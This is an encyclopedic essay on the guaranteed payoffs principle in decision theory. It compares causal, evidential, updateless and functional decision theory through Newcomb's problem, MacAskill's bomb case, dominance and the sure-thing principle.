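# The Guaranteed Payoffs Principle as a Norm of Rational Choice

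## What the principle says

The guaranteed payoffs principle is a proposed norm of rational choice. It requires an agent who knows exactly what each of her options would bring to take the best one. Suppose a $1 bill and a $100 bill lie on a table and the agent may keep one of them. She wants money, the choice affects nothing else she cares about, and she knows all this. She should take the $100, and she needs no theory of probability or causation to work that out.

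The philosopher William MacAskill named the principle in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, an essay he posted on the discussion forum LessWrong on 13 September 2019. The principle applies under what he calls "conditions of certainty", when a decision-maker has "no uncertainty about what state of nature she is in" and none about the utility (roughly, the value to her) of each action. She should then choose the action with the highest utility. MacAskill holds that any plausible decision theory must respect this, so a violation counts heavily against a theory. By his own account he wrote the essay quickly, and he aimed it at one paper, Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. But the principle can be used to test any theory of choice, by asking whether an agent who follows the theory would ever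 knowingly take the worse outcome.

### Certainty and risk

Decision theorists describe a choice with a small vocabulary. An act is something the agent can do. A state is a way the world might be that her present act does not cause, such as the weather, or what somebody else did yesterday. An act and a state together fix an outcome, and a utility is a number for how much she wants that outcome. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, gives the example of a person with an appointment who can walk or take the bus. If she walks she will arrive a little late. The bus gets her there early in light traffic and very late in heavy traffic. Bradley assigns these utilities:

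| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | −2 | 1 |
| Walk | −1 | −1 |

If she knows that the traffic is heavy, only the first column matters, and she should walk. If she knows that it is light, she should take the bus. This is choice under certainty, and textbooks spend little time on it. Bradley covers it in one sentence, saying that an agent who knows the true state should pick the option she considers best. O'Reilly's *3.2 Types of Decision-Making Environments*, from a management textbook, presents this as a description of what people do rather than as advice. People who know the consequence of every alternative will "naturally" choose the best one.

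Usually she does not know how heavy the traffic is. She has a credence in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, where 1 is certainty. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities across the states, weighted by her credences. If she thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely, the bus has an expected utility of 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Walking has an expected utility of −1, so she should take the bus. The bus has the higher expected utility as long as her credence in heavy traffic is below two-thirds. Writers call this choice under risk when the agent knows the probabilities and choice under uncertainty when she must judge them herself, though Bradley remarks that they draw the lines in different places.

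The guaranteed payoffs principle applies only to an agent who knows which state of the world she is in. Someone who takes the bus when there is an even chance of a traffic jam, and then gets stuck in one, has not violated the principle, because she did not know about the jam when she chose.

### The two conditions

MacAskill's definition of certainty requires an agent to be certain of both the state of the world and the utilities of her acts, and she can be certain of the first without the second. For example, she may know which of two bags holds an avocado sandwich and which holds a hummus sandwich, but not how good either would be for her, because she has never tasted them. The principle therefore does not yet determine which bag she should open.

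The condition on states covers every feature of the world that affects the outcome. In the choice between the two bills, for example, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a strange man nearby might be buying $1 bills for $1,000. If he is, the $1 bill is the better one to pick up, so an agent who cannot rule this out is not choosing under certainty, even if she can see both bills clearly.

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows a more important reason for requiring knowledge of the state. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, the predictor foresaw that the agent would take that box alone. If the agent is certain that the prediction is correct, she can be sure that taking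 only the opaque box will leave her with $1,000,000 and that taking both will leave her with $1,000. She can therefore attach a definite payoff to each act without knowing, before she decides, whether the million is in the box.

If certainty about payoffs were enough, the principle would seem to require taking one box, which would settle a half-century-old dispute by definition. Many philosophers would then reject the principle because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, the agent who takes one box gets her million but would have done better by taking both. MacAskill also requires the agent to know the state, so his principle does not apply here, and people on both sides of Newcomb's problem can accept it.

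### Four theories of choice

The debate over the principle involves four theories, and Newcomb's problem is a convenient way to tell them apart.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before the agent arrived. Her choice can't change that, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more either way, so a causal decision theorist takes both.

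Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on performing it. The agent asks, in effect, which act she would be most pleased to learn she had performed. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the money, so an evidential decision theorist normally takes one box, although she does not think that her act puts the money there.

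Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each observation an agent might make. An updateless agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior, the credences she had before making any observations in the problem. Possibilities that her observations have ruled out therefore still count in the calculation. In Newcomb's problem she takes one box, because agents with that policy usually find it full.

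Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere that someone computes or predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and a good predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither influences the other. The functional decision theorist therefore treats the prediction as varying with her decision, and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. She does not treat mere statistical correlations this way, such as the one between a habit and a disease when the same lesion causes both.

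*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*. FDT is closely related to UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT also selects among policies, and the researcher Abram Demski, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, called FDT an umbrella term and UDT the more concrete illustration of the idea.

### The bomb case

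In MacAskill's example against FDT, an agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and she must pay $100 to take it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would choose. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and put nothing in Left if she predicted Left. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent has a happy life and is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her choices again and she has no reputation to protect.

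Causal and evidential decision theorists both take Right, because taking Left would cause the agent's death and, given that she knows about the bomb, would also be terrible news. A functional decision theorist takes Left. She reasons that if her decision procedure produced "Left", it would have produced "Left" in the simulation too, so the predictor would have left the box empty and she would have saved $100. An updateless agent also takes Left, because she judges policies by her prior. If her policy is to take Left even on finding a bomb there, she will find no bomb and pay nothing in all but one case in a trillion trillion, whereas if her policy is to take Right, she will almost always pay the $100. Demski, replying to MacAskill, accepts this verdict and denies that it is bizarre, since Left is the best choice by the same probabilities that define the problem.

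MacAskill does not say what the simulated agent saw, and a commenter pointed out that the theories' recommendations depend on this. If the simulation showed an empty Left box, then the agent's response to a visible bomb played no part in the prediction, and an updateless agent who sees a bomb should take Right, as the other theories also recommend. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent faced the same scene, including the bomb, which is how people usually interpret the case.

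As first told, the story does not quite satisfy the principle's conditions. The agent has a note and can see into the box, but the note could be false and the bomb could fail to go off. If she gives any credence to those possibilities, she is choosing under risk. So MacAskill stipulates that she is certain of the outcome of each act. She then knows that Left will kill her and Right will cost her $100, so the functional decision theorist's choice of Left violates the principle. The predictor's tiny error rate does not make her uncertain about what is in the box. It measures how unlikely she was to end up in this position while being disposed to take Left.

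The stipulation matters more to the logic of the objection than to its intuitive appeal. In a different example, Yudkowsky and Soares price being left to die at the equivalent of $1,000,000. At that price, an agent who judges acts solely by what they would cause should prefer Left only if her credence in a working bomb is below one in ten thousand. If she is 99 percent sure of the bomb, taking Left is still terrible by causal standards, but the principle as stated does not forbid it. MacAskill thinks similar principles could be framed for near-certainty. Whether anyone can properly have credence 1 in such a matter is a separate dispute.

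He extends his conclusion beyond this one case. He allows that major work might cure some of FDT's other faults, such as the lack of a clear account of when two processes run the same algorithm, but he maintains that "FDT in any form will violate Guaranteed Payoffs". He does not prove this for every possible form, and if FDT is an umbrella term, it is hard to say what the possible forms are. But he is clearly right about the theory that Yudkowsky and Soares published, and they had accepted a violation two years before the principle was named. In a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, they hold that the agent should leave the $1,000 behind even though she can see the million dollars. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a journal, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT treats what the agent can see in the box as irrelevant and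 considers only what would be there if the theory recommended one act or the other. A variant that first held fixed everything the agent had observed would obey the principle. But it would also recommend taking the extra $1,000, which would give up one of the results that Yudkowsky and Soares count in their theory's favor.

### What the principle leaves open

Despite its name, the principle does not favor sure things over gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses a choice between $2,400 for certain and a lottery with 100 tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the sure $2,400, although the lottery is worth $2,409 on average. The principle does not rank the two options, because a person who does not know which ticket will come up does not know the state. Nor does it imply that expected utility is the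 right way to rank them. A very cautious theory, on which one should always choose the act with the least bad worst case, also satisfies the principle, because when only one state is possible, the worst case of each act is what the act will bring.

The principle also does not specify what an agent should want. Utility measures her own preferences, and the minimal form of normative decision theory that the encyclopedia describes does not address which desires are appropriate. Someone who collects $1 bills may leave the $100 on the table without being irrational. In a more serious example from Schwarz, a man is blackmailed over an indiscretion. Paying is his best act if he cares only about limiting the damage. But if he is proud enough to prefer being ruined along with his blackmailer to giving in, refusing is his best act, and he can refuse in full knowledge of the consequences without violating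 the principle. Conduct alone therefore never proves a violation. The agent who takes Left in the bomb case violates the principle only because she would rather lose $100 than burn to death.

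## How it relates to dominance and the sure-thing principle

Guaranteed Payoffs is related to dominance and the sure-thing principle, which decision theorists used long before MacAskill named Guaranteed Payoffs. The differences between these principles explain how an evidential decision theorist can accept Guaranteed Payoffs and still take one box in Newcomb's problem. They also explain how much a functional decision theorist gives up by rejecting Guaranteed Payoffs.

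### Four principles

Let u(a, k) be the utility of act a in state k. In Bradley's example, u(bus, heavy traffic) is −2. Suppose an agent can do either a or b and knows the utility of each act in each state.

- Guaranteed Payoffs: if she is certain that the state is k, and u(a, k) > u(b, k), she should not choose b.
- Could-Have-Done-Better: if she knows that b would leave her worse off than a, she should not choose b, even if she does not know how much either act would bring.
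- Dominance: if u(a, k) > u(b, k) in every state k that she considers possible, she should not choose b.
- The sure-thing principle: if she prefers a to b given that some event E happens, and also given that E does not happen, she should prefer a to b without knowing whether E happens.

As MacAskill words it, the principle requires the agent to choose the act with the highest utility. This is equivalent to ruling out every act that has lower utility than another.

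These principles depend only on which outcome is better, while expected utility also depends on how much better it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* compares an even chance of utilities 2 and 4 with an even chance of 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2.5. If the 5 becomes a 10, the four outcomes stay in the same order, but the second gamble now has the higher expected utility, 5 against 3. Someone who distrusts numerical utilities could still accept all four principles.

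Arif Ahmed formulated Could-Have-Done-Better in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, but he does not endorse it. He defends evidential decision theory, and he thinks that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem are relying on this principle, as Weirich explains in a 2015 review with the same title as the book. Ahmed's version requires that the better alternative be identifiable. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, describe an agent who must choose one of three closed boxes. She knows that the middle box contains $9, and that one of the others contains $10 and the other nothing. Because she doesn't know which box contains the $10, the principle permits her to take the $9.

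For an agent who can see her whole table of payoffs, Could-Have-Done-Better and dominance rule out the same acts. If a beats b in every state she considers possible, she knows that b is worse. The two principles can rule out different acts when she has not had time to work through the table. Spencer and Wells imagine a firefighter who calculated the expected value of entering a burning building by each of three doors, but then lost her notes. She remembers that the middle door's value was 9 and that the other two had values of 10 and 0, but not which was which. Even if one of the other doors is better in every state, Spencer and Wells think she should use the middle one, because she is in no position to know that the other door is better.

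### Links between the principles

Guaranteed Payoffs is the special case of dominance in which the agent considers only one state possible. Dominance compares options in every state she considers possible, so if k is the only such state, a dominates b when u(a, k) > u(b, k). Anyone who accepts dominance in this form must therefore accept Guaranteed Payoffs.

Whether one act dominates another depends here on which states the agent considers possible. In the bomb case, Left is $100 better than Right if Left is empty and far worse if Left contains the bomb, so neither act dominates when both states are included. Once the agent is certain that the bomb is there, only that state remains, and Right dominates. A functional decision theorist who takes Left therefore violates dominance relative to her current credences, but not relative to the table with both states.

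The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the sure-thing principle in 1954 with a story quoted in *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016). A businessman is thinking of buying a piece of property, and he considers the next presidential election relevant. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat was going to win, and that he would also buy if he knew the Republican was going to win. So he should buy, although he does not know who will win. Savage wrote that he knew of "no other extralogical principle governing decisions that finds such ready acceptance". He did not adopt the principle as an axiom in this form, because it refers to what a person knows, and knowledge would have needed axioms of its own. He instead used a more formal postulate about preferences among acts.

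Guaranteed Payoffs and the sure-thing principle together imply dominance. Suppose there are only two possible states, k₁ and k₂, and option a is better than option b in both.

1. If the agent knew that the state was k₁, she would be choosing under certainty, and Guaranteed Payoffs would tell her to prefer a.
2. If she knew that the state was k₂, Guaranteed Payoffs would again tell her to prefer a.
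3. She therefore prefers a given k₁ and also given not-k₁. By the sure-thing principle, she should prefer a without knowing the state.

With three states, the same argument shows that she should prefer *a*, given "k₁ or k₂". Applying the sure-thing principle again, to "k₁ or k₂" and k₃, shows that she should prefer *a* overall. Repeating this step extends the argument to any finite number of states.

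The sure-thing principle alone does not entail Guaranteed Payoffs, because it does not say which of two certain outcomes is better. Suppose an agent follows a perverse rule that tells her to choose the act with the lowest expected utility. Offered a $1 bill or a $100 bill, she takes the $1 whether she knows it will rain tomorrow, knows it will not, or has no idea. Her preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, but she violates Guaranteed Payoffs in all three cases.

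The reverse is also true: someone can satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs and violate the sure-thing principle. An evidential decision theorist does this in Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem in numbers

Suppose the predictor is right about 99 percent of the people who take one box and 99 percent of those who take two, and that each dollar is worth one unit of utility.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
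|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, so it dominates. Let p be the agent's credence that the million is there. A causal decision theorist uses the same p for both acts, so the expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 for taking one box and p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking both. The difference is $1,000 whatever p is. *Can you control the past?* uses a p of 1 percent, which gives $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

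An evidential decision theorist instead uses her credence in each state given each act.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Nozick presented the problem as a clash between two principles of choice, and Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) uses these same sums to set expected utility against dominance. By the evidential calculation, taking both boxes gains the sure $1,000 but loses $980,000 in expected value, because it lowers the probability of the million from 99 percent to 1 percent. With these prizes, an evidential decision theorist takes one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

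Suppose that a one-boxer opens the opaque box before she chooses. If she sees the million, she is choosing between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 under certainty, and both Guaranteed Payoffs and evidential decision theory require her to take both boxes. If she sees that the box is empty, she is choosing between $1,000 and nothing, and the same is true. So she prefers two boxes whichever she sees, but one box when she doesn't know what is inside. If the sure-thing principle holds for every event, these preferences are irrational. She can accept Guaranteed Payoffs and keep taking one box only if she denies that the sure-thing principle applies to the contents of the box.

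Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* turns this into an argument for taking both boxes, in which a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would bring you more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. You already know her advice, so you may as well follow it without looking at her, and it makes no difference whether she exists. Her advice in each case applies Guaranteed Payoffs, and following it without looking applies the sure-thing principle. An evidential decision theorist has to accept the advice in each case but reject the sure-thing step.

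She also has a reason to avoid the friend. One exercise in the same chapter is to show that she would pay £500 not to learn what is in the box. If the predictor is 99 percent reliable, whether or not the agent sees the contents, taking only the closed box without looking is worth $990,000 to her. If she looks first, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. That is strong evidence that she will find the closed box empty, so looking is worth only $11,000. The payment is therefore well worth making by her way of valuing acts, though many people find it odd to pay to stay ignorant of something that would help one choose.

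### When a state is independent of the act

Everyone, not just the evidential decision theorist, has to limit the sure-thing principle, because nobody can accept it or dominance for every way of dividing up the possibilities. The same chapter describes a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and divides the possibilities into "will pass" and "won't pass".

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
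|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is more fun whether she passes or fails, so the student concludes that she should not study. She is mistaken, because she is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and only 20 percent confident if she does not. Studying therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

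The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found the same weakness in Savage's own story. In his version, the election is for mayor, and the businessman thinks buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. Pearl adds that the businessman expects the Democrat to be a disaster for the city. Buying is a good deal after the election, whoever has won, but it may be a terrible one beforehand because it could help the Democrat win.

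According to Pearl, the mathematician Colin Blyth was the first to show, using a betting game, that the sure-thing principle can fail. In a version with made-up numbers, a hospital has records of 100 patients who took a drug and 100 who did not. You choose one of the two groups, draw a patient from it at random, and win a dollar if that patient recovered.

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Recovered overall |
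|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 |
| Did not | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 of 100 |

If you knew that your patient would be a mild case, you would rather draw from the group that did not take the drug, and the same is true if you knew the case would be severe. But if you know neither, you should draw from the group that took it, because doing so raises the probability of a mild case from 20 percent to 80 percent.

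The algebra is the same in all of these examples. Both causal and evidential decision theory value an act by a weighted average:

V(a) = Σₖ w(k, a) × u(a, k)

Here w(k, a) is the theory's weight for state k in the evaluation of act a. If every state has the same weight for a as for b, then V(a) − V(b) is the weighted average of the differences u(a, k) − u(b, k). If a is better in every state, all these differences are positive, and so is their average. If the weights change with the act, this argument fails, and b can have the higher value by making the good states more likely. The usual remedy is to restrict dominance and the sure-thing principle to states that are independent of the act.

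But "independent" can be understood in two ways. On the evidential reading, a state k is independent of the choice between a and b if the agent's credence in k is the same given either act: C(k | a) = C(k | b). On the causal reading, a state is independent if the choice makes no difference to whether it obtains. According to Dorst's *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper call a state causally independent if it would obtain were the agent to do a exactly when it would obtain were she to do b. Pearl writes the condition as P(E | do(a)) = P(E | do(b)), where "do" marks the probability of E if someone brings the act about, rather than merely observes it.

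Passing the exam depends on studying on both the causal and the evidential reading of independence. The two readings give different results in Newcomb's problem. The contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's choice, because her choice has no effect on them. But they are not evidentially independent of it, because her credence that the million is there would be 0.99 on learning that she takes one box and 0.01 on learning that she takes both. Dominance and the sure-thing principle therefore recommend taking both boxes on the causal reading and do not apply on the evidential reading.

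Guaranteed Payoffs avoids this dispute. If the agent is already certain of k, she remains certain of it whichever act she supposes herself to perform. The state has weight 1 for every act, so it is independent of the act on both readings. MacAskill could therefore use the principle against functional decision theory without choosing between causal and evidential decision theory.

### Which kind of independence?

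Defining a state as something the agent's act does not cause already includes the causal restriction. Nozick argued for such a restriction in 1969, and Pearl also defends one. Jeffrey's remedy was to require that "states are independent of acts", but because he wanted to use only ordinary probabilities, he could not distinguish causal from statistical dependence. Pearl calls this requirement overkill. For example, men may be more likely than women to seek a medical treatment. A person's choice of treatment is then evidence about their sex but does not change it, and Pearl sees no reason to deny that a treatment that is better for both men and women is better for a person of unknown sex.

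An example in Schwarz's chapter favors the causal reading. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. The agent values smoking at 1 and cancer at −10, so smoking is better by 1 whether or not she gets cancer. But if her credence in cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she does not, evidential decision theory values smoking at −7 and not smoking at −2. On this theory, it seems, she should give up a pleasure to avoid bad news about her genes. Evidential decision theorists reply that in a realistic case she would already have noticed her desire to smoke. That desire is her evidence for the gene, so acting on it would give her no further evidence. This reply may answer the example, but it does not show that the evidential reading is correct.

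But Schwarz notes that evidential independence is much easier to define than causal independence, and a case from Ahmed, described in Weirich's review, favors the evidential reading. In this case, Alice is confident that the past determines what she does, though she also regards her choice as free. She must take one of two bets on the proposition P, that the past was such as to cause her to take the second bet.

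| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Second bet | win $1 | lose $10 |

Alice can't affect the past, and the first bet is $9 better whether P is true or false. But if she takes the first bet, P is false and she loses $1, and if she takes the second, P is true and she wins $1. Ahmed thinks taking the second bet is clearly rational. Causal decision theorists reply that if P is false, Alice would have lost even more by taking the second bet. That reply is harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, because no one who believes in determinism thinks that Alice could both take the second bet and lose it.

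Pearl thinks that people find the sure-thing principle compelling because they think about acts causally. He finds it hard to imagine that a rational agent whose acts don't affect the states could have preferences that reverse the way the patients' recovery rates do. Yet one-boxers believe that Newcomb's problem is such a reversal. Weirich concludes that an appeal to dominance cannot decide between the two camps, since they disagree about how to formulate it. That seems right, but the causal camp can still say that dominance is attractive because a dominant act does better whichever state is actual, and this attraction does not obviously disappear when the act is also evidence about the state.

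Some philosophers who favor taking both boxes nevertheless reject causal dominance. Spencer and Wells describe an agent who must press either a white button or a black button, each connected to a box. One box contains $100 and the other is empty. The agent gets the contents of the box whose button she presses, plus $5 if she presses with her right hand. A predictor has put the $100 in the box she expected the agent not to choose. The predictor is right about the choice of box 90 percent of the time when the agent uses her right hand, but only 50 percent of the time when the agent uses her left. For each button, pressing with the right hand is $5 better wherever the money is. But people who use their right hand win the $100 one time in ten and average $15, while people who use their left hand win it half the time and average $50.

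Spencer and Wells think she should use her left hand. They don't think the same reasoning supports one-boxing, because people who take one box get rich by making their choice in a room that already contains a million dollars, whereas everyone who faces the buttons has the same $105 available. They also hold that choice is easy for an agent who knows what each act would actually bring: she should take the best. So if she could see where the money was, she should press that button with her right hand. They keep Guaranteed Payoffs and reject dominance, which is consistent, because dominance implies Guaranteed Payoffs but not the other way round. (The "Guaranteed Principle" that Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, later used against that theory is a different principle.)

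### Ahmed's case against Could-Have-Done-Better

Could-Have-Done-Better gives a short argument for taking both boxes. The agent doesn't know whether she will get $1,000 or $1,001,000, but she knows that taking one box would leave her $1,000 worse off than taking both. Guaranteed Payoffs yields no such argument, because it applies only when she knows the state.

Ahmed tries to undermine the principle by extending it to sequences of choices. He argues that if an agent should not choose an act she knows to be worse than an identifiable alternative, then she should not make a series of choices she knows to be worse than an identifiable alternative series. Yet causal decision theory can lead her to make such a series. In his example, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor foresaw that she would take it alone. After choosing, but before looking, she must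 bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, she is confident in the predictor, so she bets "right". If she expected the predictor to foresee her taking both boxes, she will have taken both, and she ends up with $25 for certain. She could have had $75 for certain by taking one box and betting "wrong". If she takes one box and bets "right", taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would have been $50 better in either column. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists can't accept the principle for sequences of choices, which leaves the principle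 for single choices "completely unmotivated".

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, accepts that causal decision theory violates the principle for sequences, but not that this discredits the original. The point of Could-Have-Done-Better is that one should make the most of one's present situation, and when the agent chooses a box, she does not control how she will bet later. He compares her later self to another person. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by staying silent, but neither could bring that about alone. Weirich replies similarly, distinguishing the direct control an agent has over her present act from the indirect control she has over a sequence. The reply is good as far as logic goes, but accepting it means accepting that the agent can see from the start that she is heading for $25 when $75 was available, with no other person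 to blame.

An evidential decision theorist would take one box and bet "right" in this example, and this pair of choices is also dominated by the opposite pair. This is not a problem for her, because she already rejected Could-Have-Done-Better in Newcomb's problem. Neither theory violates Guaranteed Payoffs here, since the agent never knows the prediction.

Updateless and functional decision theorists reject Guaranteed Payoffs, so they must also reject Could-Have-Done-Better and dominance by current credences, each of which implies it. Limiting dominance to evidentially independent states would not remove the conflict, because an agent who is certain of the bomb remains certain of it whichever box she takes. They can still accept the sure-thing principle if they restrict it to states that don't depend on the agent's choice and count a prediction of that choice as depending on it.

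| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory | Updateless and functional decision theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed Payoffs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could-Have-Done-Better | Yes, for single choices | No | No |
| Dominance by current credences | Yes, if the act does not affect the state | Only if the act is not evidence about the state | No |
| Sure-thing principle | If the act does not affect the event | If the act is not evidence about the event | If the event does not depend on the agent's policy or decision function |

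## The view that the principle binds every choice

Defenders of Guaranteed Payoffs think it holds for every agent in every choice, even an agent who would have ended up richer or safer if she had been disposed to break it. Their case is partly mathematical, since the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory, already comply with the principle, with one exception that evidential decision theorists have to repair.

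### Why both standard theories comply

Causal decision theory weights each state by the agent's credence in it:

U(a) = Σₖ C(k) × u(a, k)

Suppose she is certain that the state is k*. Then C(k*) = 1, every other state has credence 0, and the sum collapses to a single term:

U(a) = 1 × u(a, k*) = u(a, k*)

This holds for every act open to her, so ranking the acts by expected utility is the same as ranking them by their payoffs in k*. The top-ranked act is therefore the one that Guaranteed Payoffs requires.

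Evidential decision theory replaces C(k) with C(k | a), the agent's credence in the state given that she performs the act. The proof must therefore also show that she remains certain of the state when she supposes that she performs the act.

1. By definition, C(k* | a) = C(k* and a) / C(a), provided that C(a) is above 0.
2. She gives no credence to the state being anything other than k*. So she also gives none to "I do a, and the state is not k*", which cannot be more probable.
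3. All her credence in a therefore lies in cases where k* holds: C(a) = C(k* and a).
4. The fraction equals 1, so V(a) = u(a, k*), just as in causal decision theory.

An act is only evidence, and evidence cannot change a credence of 1. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) applies this to the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent learns nothing about the second box from her decision because she already knows what is in it.

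To run both theories on the bomb case, let burning to death have a utility of −1,000,000 and the fee a utility of −100.

| | Bomb in Left | Left empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | −1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take Right | −100 | −100 |

The agent is certain that the bomb is in Left. For a causal decision theorist, Left is worth 1 × (−1,000,000) + 0 × 0 = −1,000,000, and Right is worth −100. An evidential decision theorist evaluates Left by supposing that she takes it. She would find that very surprising, but she would still be certain of the bomb, so she gets the same values. Both agents therefore take Right and pay the $100.

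The evidential decision theorist would have taken Left if she had neither looked into the box nor read the note. Her credence in a bomb, given that she takes Left, would then have been 10⁻²⁴, so Left would have been worth −1,000,000 × 10⁻²⁴ = −10⁻¹⁸, which is far better than the −100 for Right. A causal decision theorist who expected herself to take Right would have been almost sure of a bomb even without looking, and she would have paid to take Right. The two theories can therefore disagree only when the box is closed.

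### Acts with probability zero

The evidential proof has a gap at its first step. C(k* | a) is a ratio with C(a) as its denominator, so it is undefined if the agent is certain that she will not do a. Yudkowsky and Soares account for this in their formula for evidential decision theory, which excludes acts with probability zero. They then draw a consequence that they credit to a 1977 paper by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn.

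The agent choosing between a $1 bill and a $100 bill might be certain that she will take the $1. She knows what both bills are worth and that nothing else is at stake. But her certainty about her own choice prevents her from calculating the value of taking the $100, so she considers only the $1 and takes it. She has chosen under certainty and knowingly taken the worse outcome. Her prediction about herself was correct, so comparing it with what she did won't reveal a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a suitably extreme prior can make such an agent do anything, whatever she knows about the world.

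The problem is harder to dismiss for an ideal reasoner than for people, who are rarely certain of what they will do. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an agent in a deterministic environment who has a sufficiently accurate description of it. Under that description, every act she will not perform has probability zero, so evidential reasoning cannot compare her options and may rank a worse act as the best. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's essay, raises the same difficulty for agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own behavior.

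Demski also argues that full certainty would include certainty about one's own act. If Guaranteed Payoffs applied only to agents with that certainty, evidential decision theory would never satisfy the principle in a useful way, because such an agent could evaluate only one act. But an agent can meet both of MacAskill's conditions while still deciding what to do.

If the predictor in the bomb case could never be wrong, an agent who saw the bomb could infer that she would take Right, so Left would have probability zero. With an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, Left has a tiny positive probability, which is enough for the proof.

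### Repairing the exception

Schwarz thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is mistaken. He reconstructs it as needing two claims: that an act of probability zero has an undefined value, and that any number is greater than an undefined value. He notes that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have argued against the first claim, and he does not know why anyone would find the second plausible. Rejecting only the second claim would not make the theory comply with Guaranteed Payoffs. The theory would no longer recommend the $1, but it would not recommend the $100 either, which the principle requires the agent to take.

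So the evidential decision theorist needs conditional credences that exist even when the condition has probability zero. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021), a paper on the logic of obligation, lists the three best-known ways of supplying them:

- Conditional-probability spaces treat conditional credence as basic, instead of defining it as a fraction.
- Nonstandard probability spaces allow infinitesimal credences, which are above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.
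- Lexicographic systems give the agent a sequence of probability functions in order of importance. In effect, if the first gives an event no probability, she can turn to the next.

With any of these, an agent who is sure that she will take the $1 can still work out what taking the $100 would be worth, but she might get it wrong. When conditional credence is basic, she can be certain of a state without being certain of it on the supposition of an act she has ruled out. She might be sure that she will take the $100 and that nobody nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000, yet think that if she does take the $1, there must be such a buyer. She would then value the $1 bill at $1,000 and violate the principle. Infinitesimals allow the same mistake, since one infinitesimal divided by another can be a large number.

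She can rule this out by supposing each act together with everything she has observed. If her evidence includes the state, then the state follows from what she supposes, so its conditional probability is 1 whichever act she considers. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula already conditions on the agent's observations as well as her act, and MacAskill already holds that one has credence 1 in any proposition that is part of one's evidence. With this repair, evidential decision theory satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs even for acts the agent is certain she will not perform. The repair fails only when the act contradicts the evidence, as when she considers taking Left after an infallible predictor has put a bomb there.

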